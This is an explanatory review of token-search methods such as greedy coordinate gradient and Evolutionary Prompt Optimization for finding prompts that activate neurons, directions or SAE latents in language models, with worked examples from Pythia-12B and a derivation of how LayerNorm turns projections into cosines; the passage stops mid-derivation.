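# How the choice of activation target shapes token search results in language models

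## How a token search is aimed at an internal activation

A token search is an algorithm that improves a score by editing a language model's prompt one token at a time, where a token is usually a word or piece of a word. The score may depend on the model's output, such as the probability of a particular next word, or on its internal activations, which are the numbers it computes before producing that output. Interpretability researchers, who study how models work internally, use scores based on activations to find text that makes a given component respond strongly or puts the model into a given state.

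The usual alternative to token search is to run a large body of text through the model and keep the passages with the highest activations. This takes little compute per component if one wants thousands of components at once. But the corpus may not contain the strongest trigger, and some properties may mostly occur together in it. *ADAPT* (Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins, 2026) gives the example of a concept that occurs mostly in one language, where corpus examples make it hard to tell whether the component responds to the concept or to the language. A token search constructs its own text, so it can avoid both problems. But its results depend on the exact quantity it optimizes, and targets that sound alike in English, such as "activate this direction" and "match this state", can lead to quite different prompts.

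### What there is to aim at

A transformer, the kind of network behind current language models, turns each token into a vector (its embedding) and passes it through a stack of layers. Each layer adds its output to a running vector at each token position, called the residual stream. A hidden state is the full residual-stream vector at one layer and one position. Because information flows only from earlier tokens to later ones, a hidden state depends only on the text up to that position. *Eliciting Chain-of-Thought in Base LLMs via Gradient-Based Representation Optimization* (2025) describes it as the representation of the sequence so far, from which the model computes its probabilities for the next token.

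Each layer also contains an MLP block, a small feed-forward network, and a neuron is one coordinate of that block's intermediate layer. A direction is any vector in the space of hidden states. A common way to make one is to subtract the average hidden state over texts that don't show some trait from the average over texts that do. Saini, Tang and Liu (2026) did this for traits such as sycophancy in *Bridging Mechanistic Interpretability and Prompt Engineering with Gradient Ascent*. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate network trained to rewrite hidden states as sums of a few learned directions, and an SAE latent is one of its units. Researchers often prefer latents to neurons as targets because a single neuron tends to respond to several unrelated things.

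Normalization layers rescale the residual stream before it enters each block. RMSNorm divides a hidden state by the root mean square of its coordinates, and LayerNorm does the same after subtracting their mean. The next block therefore receives a vector of standard size, regardless of the original's length.

### Greedy coordinate gradient

This kind of search is easy for image models, where one can repeatedly compute how the score changes with each pixel and adjust all the pixels slightly. Text is harder because there is nothing halfway between two tokens. Poerner, Roth and Schütze (2018), in *Interpretable Textual Neuron Representations for NLP*, tried the image method on a small recurrent network by adjusting the embedding vectors directly. The average cosine similarity between an optimized vector and the embedding of the nearest real word was only 0.24 (1 would mean the same direction),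 so replacing the vector with that word undid most of the optimization. They did better with a relaxation that keeps a probability distribution over words at each position and slowly sharpens it towards one word. But Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar (2024), in *Fluent Dreaming for Language Models*, point out that an earlier attempt with this relaxation failed on BERT, a larger transformer. Their search keeps the prompt in real tokens throughout and uses gradients only to suggest token changes.

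They built it on greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), which Zou and colleagues introduced in 2023. One round goes like this:

1. Write the prompt as a stack of one-hot vectors, one per position, each with a 1 in the slot of its token and 0 everywhere else. Multiplying a one-hot vector by the embedding matrix gives the same result as looking the token up. The difference is that a multiplication has a derivative and a lookup doesn't.
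2. Run the model, compute the score and backpropagate it to the one-hot vectors. This yields one number for every position and every token in the vocabulary. If $g_i$ is the gradient of the score with respect to the embedding at position $i$, and $E_w$ is the embedding of token $w$, the number is $g_i \cdot E_w$. Swapping the present token $u$ for $w$ should change the score by roughly $g_i \cdot (E_w - E_u)$, and since $E_u$ is the same for every candidate at that position, sorting by $g_i \cdot E_w$ is enough.
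3. Shortlist the top $k$ replacement tokens at each position.
4. Make a batch of new prompts, each with a single swap from the shortlist at a random position.
5. Run every new prompt through the model, measure its real score, and keep the best.

The search relies heavily on the forward passes in step 5 because the estimate in step 2 is rough. It treats the model as linear over the whole distance between two embeddings, which isn't small. Cardoso and colleagues tested the estimate on 50 SAE latents in Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google. The swaps that improved the score were spread almost evenly across the gradient ranks in the shortlist, so a better rank hardly made an improvement more likely, though the largest improvements came disproportionately from the top ranks. The estimate also undervalued some tokens that would have helped, mostly punctuation and formatting, so the tokens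 in a finished prompt partly reflect the shortlist and not only the target. The test covered only SAE latents, and the estimate might do better or worse on other kinds of target.

GCG is also a greedy search, so it can get stuck. On a second set of 50 latents, weighted towards difficult ones, Cardoso and colleagues ran GCG several times from the same starting prompt. Random choices during the search alone produced a median spread in final activation of 0.20 times the highest activation in the corpus. The starting prompt also affected the result, with model-generated text beating random tokens in 62% of comparisons. A comparison of two targets based on one run each therefore partly reflects chance. ADAPT, the search that Cardoso and colleagues propose, grows several separate families of starting prompts and alternates between gradient-guided token swaps and sampling tokens from the model's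 predictions.

### Evolutionary Prompt Optimization

A search that only maximizes an activation usually returns gibberish. Evolutionary Prompt Optimization (EPO), the algorithm of Thompson and colleagues, adds a fluency penalty. For a prompt $p$ of $n$ tokens it maximizes

$$L_\lambda(p) = f(p) - \frac{\lambda}{n}\sum_{i=0}^{n-1} H\big(m(p_{\le i}),\, p_{i+1}\big)$$

where $f(p)$ is the internal quantity and $H$ is the cross-entropy, here the negative logarithm of the probability that the language model $m$ assigned to the token that actually comes next. The average is low for text the model finds predictable. For 12-token slices of the Pile, a large text corpus, it is 3.7 with a standard deviation of 1.1, and on that basis Thompson and colleagues count anything below about 6 as ordinary text. The weight $\lambda$ is an exchange rate: how much activation one unit of cross-entropy costs.

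No single weight $\lambda$ on the fluency penalty suits every feature, so EPO uses several at once. The experiments on Pythia-12B, an open model with 12 billion parameters, used eight prompts of 12 tokens and eight values of $\lambda$ between 0.1 and 10, spaced evenly on a logarithmic scale. In each iteration, the algorithm computes a gradient of the whole objective, including the penalty, for each prompt. It then shortlists 512 tokens per position for that prompt and creates 32 children, each with one token swapped. It pools all 256 children and, for each $\lambda$, keeps the one with the highest $L_\lambda$, whichever parent it came from. The same child can be kept for several values of $\lambda$; forbidding this made the results substantially worse. After 300 iterations, or 76,800 candidates, the output is a range of prompts from fluent and weakly activating to garbled and strongly activating.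 GCG is the special case with one prompt and $\lambda = 0$.

Every 30 iterations, EPO restarts by drawing a $\lambda$ at random between 0.667 and 6, keeping the best prompt under that value and deleting the other seven. The population is much worse immediately afterwards, but Thompson and colleagues report that ten iterations later it is typically better at every level of fluency than before the restart. Even with restarts, the search can still get stuck. If an important word consists of two tokens, changing either one alone makes the prompt much less fluent and may not increase the activation, so a search that swaps one token at a time may never reach a better word that requires changing both. Graham, Stevinson and colleagues (2025), in *ContextBench*, identify the same weakness and periodically have another language model rewrite the prompts, so that several tokens can change together.

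Because of the penalty, rescaling the target can change which prompts the search keeps, even though the model is the same. Suppose a garbled prompt has activation 8 and cross-entropy 8, and a fluent one has activation 5 and cross-entropy 4. They tie at $\lambda = 0.75$, so with the eight values above, four slots keep the garbled prompt and four keep the fluent one. Multiplying the activations by 100 moves the tie to $\lambda = 75$, far above the range, and all eight slots keep the garbled prompt. Dividing the original activations by 10 gives 0.8 and 0.5, which are plausible values for a cosine. The tie then falls to $\lambda = 0.075$, and all eight slots keep the fluent prompt. Thompson and colleagues warn that their settings assume a target on about the same scale as the cross-entropy.

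The fluency penalty lowers the activations that the search reaches, even at sensible settings. When Cardoso and colleagues added it to GCG at weights from 0.3 to 9, higher weights gave lower activations across the whole set of difficult latents. Human raters also found the prompts from $\lambda = 1$ about as interpretable as those from plain GCG. The penalty is better thought of as a constraint on which text counts as an answer than as an aid to finding one.

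### The choices that define a target

GCG and EPO work with nearly any differentiable score, so the researcher has to choose one. This means choosing a layer, a token position, a quantity to measure, a scoring function and, if several positions count, a rule for combining them.

The choice of layer determines how much processing the model has done before the activation is read. Saini and colleagues used activations from layer 25 of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, and from layer 20 of Gemma 3 4B. In their experience, early layers did not yet separate traits like sycophancy, and intervening at the final layers was often too late to change the answer.

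The last position is the most common place to read the activation because every token in the prompt can affect it there. If the search reads an earlier position, edits after that position cannot change the activation. But when a search can only append tokens, reading at the last position means that each new token moves the reading position. Cardoso and colleagues give the hypothetical example of a latent that responds only to the token "foo". The search would end up producing "foo foo foo", even though improving the context to the left of a single "foo" might have worked better.

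Text that the search doesn't edit also affects the results. *Evolutionary prompt optimization for SAE feature*, a 2024 post by Shabalin and colleagues on the AI Alignment Forum, found that word fragments such as "increa" and "maneu" kept taking over the first position because the model gave them a high probability as openings, which the fluency penalty favored. Putting the model's usual chat prefix before the prompt fixed this. Saini and colleagues go further and attach each candidate to a changing batch of task questions, so that a prompt has to work alongside different questions.

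When a search scores activations at several token positions, the rule for combining them can change which prompt ranks higher. For example, suppose one 12-token prompt has an activation of 12 at a single token and 0 at the rest, while another has an activation of 3 at every token. The first ranks higher by maximum (12 against 3), and the second ranks higher by mean (3 against 1). Graham and colleagues ran EPO with both rules and concluded that the maximum worked better, partly because their reference examples came from a database that selects passages by maximum activation.

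A search that targets two activations, $a$ and $b$, also needs a rule for combining them into one score. A plain sum gives the same score to activations of 8 and 0 as to activations of 4 and 4. Ignoring a small offset, the Alignment Forum post uses $(a^{0.1} + b^{0.1})^{10}$, which gives 8 for the uneven pair and 4,096 for the even one.

### The scores

Write $h$ for the hidden state that the search reads, $v$ for a direction, $t$ for a target state, and $\|h\|$ for the length of $h$. The scores in common use are these:

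- Single coordinate: $h_j$, or for a neuron the corresponding coordinate $a_j$ of the MLP's intermediate layer.
- Projection: $h \cdot v = \sum_j h_j v_j$.
- SAE latent: $\mathrm{ReLU}(w \cdot h + b)$, where $w$ and $b$ are the latent's learned weights and bias, and ReLU replaces negative numbers by zero.
- Cosine similarity: $\dfrac{h \cdot v}{\|h\|\,\|v\|}$, with $t$ in place of $v$ if the target is a state.
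- Squared error: $\|h - t\|^2 = \sum_j (h_j - t_j)^2$, which the search minimizes.

A single coordinate is the projection onto one of the axes. An SAE latent is nearly a projection, but it is zero wherever $w \cdot h + b$ is negative. The gradient is also zero there, so step 3 of GCG has nothing to sort by. This is partly why the two-latent score includes an offset. Some SAEs have a stricter cutoff. A JumpReLU latent stays at zero until its input passes a learned threshold, and a top-$k$ SAE keeps only the $k$ largest latents at each position. The Alignment Forum post avoids the bias by taking the dot product of $h$ with the latent's decoder direction, the vector that the latent contributes when the SAE rebuilds the hidden state. This is a projection, and its values are not comparable with ordinary latent activations.

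Papers sometimes use different names for equivalent scores. Saini and colleagues use what they call a scaled projection, $-\,h \cdot v / \|h\|$. Since $\|v\|$ is fixed during a search, this ranks prompts exactly as the negative cosine does. The sign is negative because they want to move away from the trait. In their experiments with directions, Thompson and colleagues normalize the hidden state before projecting it. Mean squared error ranks prompts the same way as squared error, since it only divides by the number of coordinates.

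### One target, four winners

A two-dimensional example shows how far these scores can disagree. Let the direction be $v = (1, 0)$ and the target state $t = (3, 4)$, and suppose a search has found four prompts with hidden states A = (10, 10), B = (2, 0), C = (3, 3) and D = (6, 8).

| Candidate | Projection on v | Cosine with v | Squared error to t | Cosine with t |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A = (10, 10) | **10** | 0.71 | 85 | 0.99 |
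| B = (2, 0) | 2 | **1.00** | 17 | 0.60 |
| C = (3, 3) | 3 | 0.71 | **1** | 0.99 |
| D = (6, 8) | 6 | 0.60 | 25 | **1.00** |

Each candidate scores best on a different measure. A has the largest projection on $v$ because it is long, even though half of its squared length comes from components orthogonal to $v$. B has the smallest projection of the four, but its cosine with $v$ is perfect because it has no component in any other direction. A search on cosine can therefore improve its score by removing everything else from the hidden state, without adding any more of $v$. C is nearest to $t$ in squared error, which counts differences in both length and angle. D is exactly twice $t$, so its cosine with $t$ is perfect, but its squared error is 25 times that of C.

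Which of these should win depends on what the rest of the model does with the vector. After RMSNorm (leaving out its learned scaling), A and C both become (1, 1), so the next block receives identical input from them. D and $t$ also become identical. This only partly supports using cosine, because the block adds its output back to the unnormalized residual stream, and the same addition changes the direction of a short vector more than that of a long one. Later blocks can therefore receive different inputs from A and C.

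### Maximizing and matching

A token search usually looks for tokens that maximize a projection, neuron or latent. A search that uses squared error instead looks for tokens whose activation matches a given state, and the two kinds of search have different criteria for success.

A search that maximizes an activation has no natural stopping point. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{56}$ prompts of length 12, and nobody knows the highest activation among them. Cardoso and colleagues therefore divide the activation a search finds by the highest one in a corpus. A ratio above 1 shows that the search found a higher activation than any in the corpus, but that activation could still be far below the maximum.

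When the target state came from a real text, running that text through the same model gives zero matching error, apart from rounding. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) uses this to recover text from hidden states, one position at a time. It first optimizes a continuous stand-in for the token by mean squared error, then chooses a real token and measures the error again, so the final error is that of the real token. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) also uses a continuous stand-in and tries real tokens in order of their distance from it. If the target is an average over many texts, there may be no prompt that produces it, so a remaining error might mean either that the search failed or that the target is unreachable.

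A search can also match a single number, but this constrains the activation much less. In the example, C has the same projection on $v$ as $t$, 3, and so does every other point with a first coordinate of 3. In Pythia-12B, whose hidden states have 5,120 coordinates, fixing one projection leaves 5,119 dimensions free. One number is enough for some experiments. *Large Language Models as Model Organisms for Human Associative Learning* (2025) used GCG to find pairs of tokens with a chosen degree of similarity inside the model. The search started from a token paired with itself and replaced the second copy until the cosine similarity of the two internal representations fell within a set range.

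## A single neuron: the "example" neuron in Pythia-12B

Thompson and colleagues looked most closely at neuron 5 in layer 10 of Pythia-12B (L10.N5), which responds strongly to phrases that introduce an example. They ran EPO on it 60 times, each time from different random 12-token prompts.

The highest activation in a run ranged from 2.4 to 10.2, depending only on the random seed. Among prompts with cross-entropy below 5, which are fairly ordinary text, the highest activation ranged from 0 to 8.6, so the worst runs found no fluent prompt that activated the neuron.

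The spread affects what one would conclude about the neuron, because different kinds of text activate it at different levels. Nearly every prompt that activates it above about 5 contains a phrase related to examples, while below that level many unrelated prompts activate it too. Someone who ran the search only once and got the run that peaked at 2.4 would probably never learn that the neuron is related to examples. Repeating the search is practical, at least for one neuron, because a run takes about 200 seconds on a single workstation GPU and 60 runs take a little over three hours.

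### What the search found

All 14 of the prompts that Thompson and colleagues list for this neuron end with the phrase that seems to trigger it. These are ten of the endings:

| End of the prompt | Kind of text | Activation | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| so for example | plain phrase | 7.34 | 3.48 |
| (so if | plain phrase | 6.52 | 4.95 |
| ejemplo | Spanish for "example" | 7.64 | 9.66 |
| Exsample | misspelling | 5.04 | 3.89 |
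| (For exampl, | misspelling | 8.06 | 6.85 |
| (ie example, if | stacked phrases | 6.71 | 3.81 |
| example f.ie. | stacked phrases | 7.43 | 8.02 |
| for EX'd example | stacked phrases | 8.85 | 7.25 |
| (so for example | highest activations | 10.13 | 7.68 |
| %). example, | highest activations | 10.16 | 8.16 |

The neuron also responds to "exmaple", and to "example" with a line break in the middle. Their token sequences differ from that of the correctly spelled word, so the model has apparently done enough processing by layer 10 to treat all three alike.

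Thompson and colleagues call the stacked phrases adversarial. They suggest that the neuron responds to several phrases, so a prompt containing more than one of them gets a higher activation. The listed prompts support this only weakly. "Example f.ie." reaches 7.43, barely more than the plain "so for example" at 7.34, and the two highest activations come from prompts that end in a single ordinary phrase. Testing the idea would require removing one phrase from a stacked prompt and leaving the rest unchanged.

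The earlier part of the prompt also matters. Two of the prompts end in "so for example", but their activations are 7.34 and 10.13. In the second, the phrase follows garbled text about percentages and an opening bracket. Of the 14 prompts, seven have an opening bracket just before the trigger and four mention a percentage or contain a percent sign. The set is small and hand-picked, but it suggests that "the example neuron" is a rough label even for activations above 5.

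### Comparison with the Pile

Thompson and colleagues compared these prompts with the 64 strongest examples from 500 million tokens of the Pile. At a cross-entropy of 4, the search found activations 1 to 1.5 higher than those of the corpus examples. It also found much stronger activations in text less fluent than any of the corpus examples.

The search's sixty runs of 76,800 candidates each total about 4.6 million prompts, or 55 million tokens, roughly a ninth as many tokens as the corpus scan. But the search also needs gradients, and unlike the corpus scan, it has to be rerun for each new neuron.

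The Pile would be enough to show that L10.N5 responds to "for example" and "i.e.". The search also finds combinations like "example f.ie.", which would be almost impossible to find in the Pile. Such combinations are useful for working out how the earlier layers detect the phrases, but less useful for learning what usually activates the neuron, since almost nobody writes them.

### Why such different texts score well

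The activation of an MLP neuron in Pythia is

$$a = \mathrm{GELU}(w \cdot x + b)$$

where $x$ is the hidden state after normalization, $w$ and $b$ are the neuron's learned weights and bias, and GELU is a function that leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and brings negative ones close to zero. The search sees only $a$. Two prompts can have very different hidden states and still get the same score, provided that $w \cdot x$ is the same.

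A made-up case shows how this could produce both the variety above 5 and the unrelated text below it. Suppose that an example phrase adds 6 to $w \cdot x$, an opening bracket adds 1, a percentage adds 1.5, and various other words add 1 each. A prompt with the phrase, the bracket and the percentage gets 8.5. A prompt with four of the other words gets 4 without mentioning examples. A prompt without the phrase would need an unlikely number of small contributions to reach 8, so most high-scoring prompts contain the phrase. Real contributions don't simply add up, because the earlier layers combine tokens nonlinearly.

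Normalization fixes the length of the hidden state, apart from a learned rescaling that can be folded into $w$, so a prompt can raise the activation only by turning the state towards $w$. For positive activations, ranking prompts by activation therefore gives the same order as ranking them by the cosine between $w$ and the mean-subtracted state.

A neuron is polysemantic if it responds strongly to several concepts that humans see as unrelated. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, attributes this partly to superposition, in which a model represents more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over many neurons. L10.N5 is polysemantic at low activations and much less so at high ones, but some neurons have no activation range where they are easy to interpret.

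### Neurons without a clear theme

The search found prompts that activate neuron 1000 in layer 3 more strongly than the strongest corpus example, which had an activation of 4.6, but Thompson and colleagues could not find a single explanation for them. The strongest prompts contain words for components, such as "nodal", "modules" and "subsystem", but also list markers such as "1:" and "2:", and the word "depending".

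To see which tokens mattered, Thompson and colleagues took each token in turn and tried 32 replacements chosen using the gradient. If even the best replacement lowered the activation sharply, the exact token was important. For this neuron, only the last few tokens made much difference, which they describe as common in early layers.

They also ran EPO once on each of six neurons that they had not selected for being interesting, which gives a better idea of what to expect from an arbitrary neuron. Perplexity in the table is the exponential of cross-entropy, so a perplexity of 100 corresponds to a cross-entropy of about 4.6.

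| Neuron | Best activation with perplexity below 100 | Best activation overall | Perplexity of the overall best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 2, neuron 0 | 2.59 | 6.71 | 156,520 |
| Layer 7, neuron 1 | 0.22 | 3.41 | 3,100 |
| Layer 12, neuron 2 | 4.95 | 6.78 | 14,559 |
| Layer 17, neuron 3 | 3.03 | 3.62 | 7,854 |
| Layer 22, neuron 4 | 2.60 | 5.41 | 1,666 |
| Layer 27, neuron 5 | 3.02 | 4.59 | 1,559 |

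Some of the prompts hint at a theme. Those for the layer 17 neuron are all about television, and most of those for the layer 7 neuron are about why something was created. The rest are harder to interpret. For example, the fluent prompts for the layer 12 neuron all end in "escaped entirely un".

Even the apparent themes are weak evidence, because each comes from a single run. Eight of the twelve prompts the search returned for the layer 17 neuron contain the words "hit on TV, streaming online". These are small edits of one prompt, so they aren't eight separate signs that the neuron is about television. Cardoso and colleagues consider this a general weakness of EPO, because all the prompts compete in one pool, which quickly fills with variants of the same text.

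The fluency cutoff can also mislead. With perplexity limited to below 100, the layer 7 neuron looks almost inactive at 0.22, but the same run found a prompt with activation 1.98 at a perplexity of 112. Because L10.N5 varied so much between seeds, a low figure in the table could reflect either the neuron or an unlucky run.

### Earlier searches on single units

In the recurrent network that Poerner and colleagues studied in 2018, single hidden units were too easy to maximize to be a useful test. A tanh function keeps their activations between −1 and 1, and many inputs bring a unit close to 1, so the score barely distinguishes between those inputs. The researchers therefore grouped units whose activations rose and fell together, and maximized each group's average instead.

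They did search on single units in the network's output layer, where there is no such ceiling. One is the "race" neuron, whose value is the model's score for "race" as the next word. The best five-word phrase in the corpus was "finish line at a horse", with an activation of 9.45. The search reached 13.32 with a jumble of words about horses and motorcycles. The corpus result alone would have suggested that the neuron is about horse racing. Horses and motorcycles do have something in common here, since "race" could follow either.

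In *Investigating the Encoding of Words in BERT's Neurons using Feature Textualization*, Baeumel, Vijayakumar and colleagues (2023) replaced the word in a one-word BERT input with a continuous vector, which didn't have to match any real word, and adjusted the vector to maximize one neuron at a time. (Their "neurons" are coordinates of each layer's output, not of the MLP's intermediate layer.) Across 924 neurons, the optimized vectors reached an average activation of 42.5. The best real word for each neuron, which they found by trying the whole vocabulary, averaged 1.28.

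The vectors didn't resemble words. Their average cosine similarity with the nearest word embedding was 0.124, and for 99.7% of the neurons the nearest word was not the one that activated the neuron most. Baeumel and colleagues conclude that words use only about 3% of a neuron's potential, and that explaining a neuron through words therefore doesn't faithfully describe what it encodes.

I don't think that follows for anyone whose question is how a model behaves on text.

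BERT never receives such vectors in normal use, and Baeumel and colleagues acknowledge that they may be adversarial inputs from an uninterpretable part of the space. A token search can't reach these vectors.

For each of 100 words, they then picked the neurons that the word activated most relative to each neuron's usual maximum, and optimized a vector for the group's average activation. The word nearest to the optimized vector was never the original word with 10 neurons, but it was in 67% of cases with 250 neurons and 65% with 450.

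The search maximized the average of the 250 numbers, which is itself a single number, the projection onto a direction with 250 equal entries. The 250 numbers therefore didn't each constrain the input separately. This target differs from a single neuron because Baeumel and colleagues used the word itself to choose the direction. A single number can be a fairly specific target if it measures the right combination of coordinates, but one arbitrary coordinate usually isn't that combination.

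### The interpretability illusion

The examples that activate a neuron most strongly in one dataset can look consistent and still misrepresent the neuron. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) ran sentences from several datasets through BERT to see what individual neurons encode. Within one dataset, a neuron seemed to represent a single concept, but different datasets suggested unrelated concepts for the same neuron.

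Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the illusion partly to the geometry of BERT's embedding space and partly to each corpus covering only a narrow part of possible English. They found the same effect for linear combinations of neurons, so studying a direction instead of a single neuron doesn't remove it.

A token search isn't tied to one corpus, which should help, but it covers only the prompts it can reach from its starting prompts by single-token swaps, and it deliberately seeks extreme activations. Thompson and colleagues accept that its results can therefore mislead. They mention two remedies from work on image models, which are looking at examples from several activation levels and adding a reward for prompts that differ from each other. They would most like to see a search for prompts that activate the same neuron through different circuits in the earlier layers, but they did not test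 one. Running EPO from many seeds already gives some useful variety because the runs get stuck in different places, although this spread also makes the maximum harder to measure.

*Neurons Speak in Ranges* (Haider, Rizwan and colleagues, 2025) provides some newer evidence for looking at several activation levels. The researchers recorded hidden-state coordinates while language models read texts with known topics. For the coordinates most associated with a topic, different topics tended to produce different ranges of activation, with limited overlap. In Llama 3.2 3B, news stories that activated coordinate 1525 near its average for technology texts were about chips and processors, while those near the upper end mixed technology with business. Maximizing this coordinate could therefore overshoot the topic it is most associated with. The ranges overlapped much more in early layers, so looking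 at several levels may not help with a neuron such as neuron 1000 in layer 3.

*NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) deals with the problem by allowing more than one explanation per neuron. The method takes strongly activating text from both chat logs and web pages, has a language model propose explanations, and sorts these into separate concepts. This gave about 4.5 to 5.5 concepts per neuron in Llama 3.1 8B, and 2.2 to 2.5 in Gemma 2 2B and Qwen3 4B. The exact counts depend on how finely the method divides concepts, but if a neuron has five triggers, a search for the highest activation will tend to return only the strongest one.

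### Neurons in newer models

Token searches on individual MLP neurons seem to have become rare since 2024. Graham et al. and Cardoso et al. both target SAE latents, which Graham et al. describe as a more precise unit. We therefore have little direct evidence on whether the results for L10.N5 carry over to newer models, and there is a specific reason to expect differences.

Many newer models, including Llama and Gemma, use gated neurons, whose activation is a product of two numbers:

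$$a = \mathrm{Swish}(w_{\text{gate}} \cdot x)\,(w_{\text{in}} \cdot x)$$

Swish is a smooth function much like GELU, which Gemma uses. Either factor can be positive or negative, so the neuron has four sign combinations, and a positive activation can come from two positive factors or two negative ones. *GLUScope* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2026) shows that these cases can behave quite differently. It examines a neuron that makes the word "again" more likely, in the last layer of the open model OLMo-7B. The strongest examples had no obvious pattern when both factors were positive, but when both were negative, which happened 17% of the time, "again" was often the correct next word or at least a plausible one.

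A search that maximized this neuron would probably miss the readable case, in which both factors are negative. Swish never goes below about −0.28, so if the second factor is −10, the product is at most about 2.8. If both factors are 5 before Swish is applied, the product is almost 25. Gerstner and Schütze used corpus examples and did not run a search, but a future search could target each sign combination separately and reject any prompt whose factors have the wrong signs.

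## A direction: random vectors in Pythia-12B and the effect of normalization

A search on a neuron follows the neuron's weight vector, a direction that the model learned in training. Thompson and colleagues also ran EPO on random directions to see how far a prompt can move the residual stream in an arbitrary direction. They normalized each hidden state before scoring it, which changes what a search for a large projection rewards.

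### Fifty directions at each of seven layers

The quantity to maximize was

$$f(p) = \left(\frac{x_L(p) - \mu}{\sigma}\right)\cdot v$$

where $x_L(p)$ is the hidden state at layer $L$ for the prompt $p$, $v$ is a random vector with 5,120 coordinates, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are a mean and a standard deviation. Thompson and colleagues call this the alignment. They drew 50 vectors at each of layers 4, 8, 12, 16, 20, 24 and 28, which makes 350 targets, and compared three ways of finding a high-scoring prompt for each. One was to try 1,024 prompts of random tokens, another was to scan 100 million tokens of the Pile, and the third was EPO.

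Some directions are much easier to align with than others, so Thompson and colleagues normalized the alignment scores. For each vector and layer, they subtracted the mean alignment of the 1,024 random prompts and divided by the standard deviation of those prompts' alignments. The resulting z-score is the number of standard deviations by which a prompt's alignment exceeds the random prompts' mean.

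EPO reached the highest z-scores when there was no limit on how garbled its prompts could be. When its prompts had to have a cross-entropy below 6, the scan of the Pile reached slightly higher z-scores, though the results were broadly similar. The limit applied only to EPO, because Thompson and colleagues count anything from the Pile as ordinary text. If cross-entropy in the Pile is roughly normally distributed, about 2% of 12-token passages exceed 6, so the scan's highest-scoring passage could sometimes be one that EPO would have had to discard.

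For the "example" neuron, by contrast, the search outperformed the corpus even in fairly ordinary text, but that comparison pooled 60 runs on one neuron. Sixty runs for each of 350 directions would take about 49 days on the same GPU, so the random directions probably had far fewer runs each. The neuron also has a short, common phrase for the search to find, and a random direction probably doesn't.

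EPO still produced fluent prompts with fairly little loss of alignment. Among prompts within three standard deviations of the best alignment, the most fluent had cross-entropies distributed much like those of text from the Pile.

Thompson and colleagues illustrate EPO's efficiency by saying that a draw 7.5 standard deviations above the mean of a Gaussian would take around one trillion attempts. The correct figure is about 31 trillion, since the probability of exceeding 7.5 is about $3.2 \times 10^{-14}$. One trillion attempts corresponds to about 7.0 standard deviations. The correction makes random sampling even less efficient by comparison, but both figures assume that the alignments of random prompts stay Gaussian far into the tail. The best of 1,024 Gaussian draws is typically only about 3.2 standard deviations above the mean, so the random prompts don't reach far enough into the tail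 to test this assumption.

EPO moved the residual stream well beyond the random prompts at every layer, but its z-scores were much lower in the middle layers. Thompson and colleagues don't explain why. The z-score is a ratio, so it could be lower because prompts can't move the hidden state as far in those layers, or because random prompts already vary more there.

### How a projection becomes a cosine

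Without normalization, the projection of a hidden state $x$ on $v$ is

$$x \cdot v = \|x\|\,\|v\|\cos(x, v)$$

so of two states at the same acute angle to $v$, the longer one scores higher. A search can therefore make progress by finding prompts with long hidden states, even if they point no more towards $v$ than before.

LayerNorm removes this option. Leaving out its learned parameters and a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, it computes the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of the $d$ coordinates of one hidden state, subtracts $\mu$ from every coordinate and divides by $\sigma$. Write $\tilde{x}$ for the state after the subtraction. By the definition of the standard deviation,

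$$\sigma = \sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_{j}(x_j - \mu)^2} = \frac{\|\tilde{x}\|}{\sqrt{d}}$$

and so

$$\mathrm{LN}(x) = \frac{\tilde{x}}{\sigma} = \sqrt{d}\,\frac{\tilde{x}}{\|\tilde{x}\|}, \qquad \mathrm{LN}(x)\cdot v = \sqrt{d}\,\|v\|\cos(\tilde{x}, v).$$

*On the Expressivity Role of LayerNorm in Transformers' Attention* (2023) derives the first of these results and notes that subtracting the mean is itself a projection, which removes the part of $x$ along the all-ones vector $(1, 1, \dots, 1)$. Dividing by the standard deviation then always gives the result length $\sqrt{d}$. Since $\sqrt{d}$ and $\|v\|$ are constant during a search, maximizing the projection after LayerNorm means maximizing the cosine with $v$.

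The following hidden states have four coordinates, and the target direction is $v = (1, 0, 0, 0)$.

| Hidden state | Projection before LayerNorm | State after LayerNorm | Projection after LayerNorm |
|---|---|---|---|
| (5, 1, 1, 1) | 5 | (1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58) | **1.73** |
| (10, 10, 2, 2) | 10 | (1, 1, −1, −1) | 1 |
| (15, 11, 11, 11) | **15** | (1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58) | **1.73** |

The second state has a larger projection than the first before LayerNorm and a smaller one afterwards. The third state is the first with 10 added to every coordinate, which triples the raw projection but doesn't change the normalized one.

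The normalized score also has a maximum, which is 1.73 here. This is below $\sqrt{4} = 2$ because the coordinates of a normalized state must sum to zero and those of $v$ don't. For a random $v$ of length 1 in Pythia-12B, the sum-to-zero constraint has a negligible effect, and the maximum is about $\sqrt{5120} \approx 71.6$.

A z-score of 7.5 is far below that ceiling. The squared projection of a vector of length $\sqrt{d}$ onto a unit vector $v$, averaged over all directions of $v$, is exactly 1. The standard deviation among random prompts is therefore typically no more than about 1, so a gain of 7.5 standard deviations adds at most about 7.5 to the projection. That corresponds to a cosine of roughly 0.1, or an angle of about 84°. A prompt can thus be extremely unlikely under random sampling and still produce a hidden state almost perpendicular to its target.

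The paper doesn't give the length of $v$. The length doesn't affect the z-scores, but it affects the search by changing how strong the fluency penalty is relative to the alignment. If $v$ has length 1, alignments are on about the same scale as cross-entropy. If each coordinate came from a standard normal distribution, $v$ would have length about 71.6, and the same weights $\lambda$ would penalize garbled text less, relative to the alignment, by the same factor.

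### The gradient after normalization

The gradient of the raw projection with respect to the hidden state is simply $v$, whatever the prompt. For the projection after LayerNorm, write $\tilde{v}$ for $v$ minus its mean and $u = \tilde{x}/\|\tilde{x}\|$ for the current direction of the state. Differentiating gives

$$\nabla_x f = \frac{\sqrt{d}}{\|\tilde{x}\|}\,\big(\tilde{v} - (\tilde{v}\cdot u)\,u\big).$$

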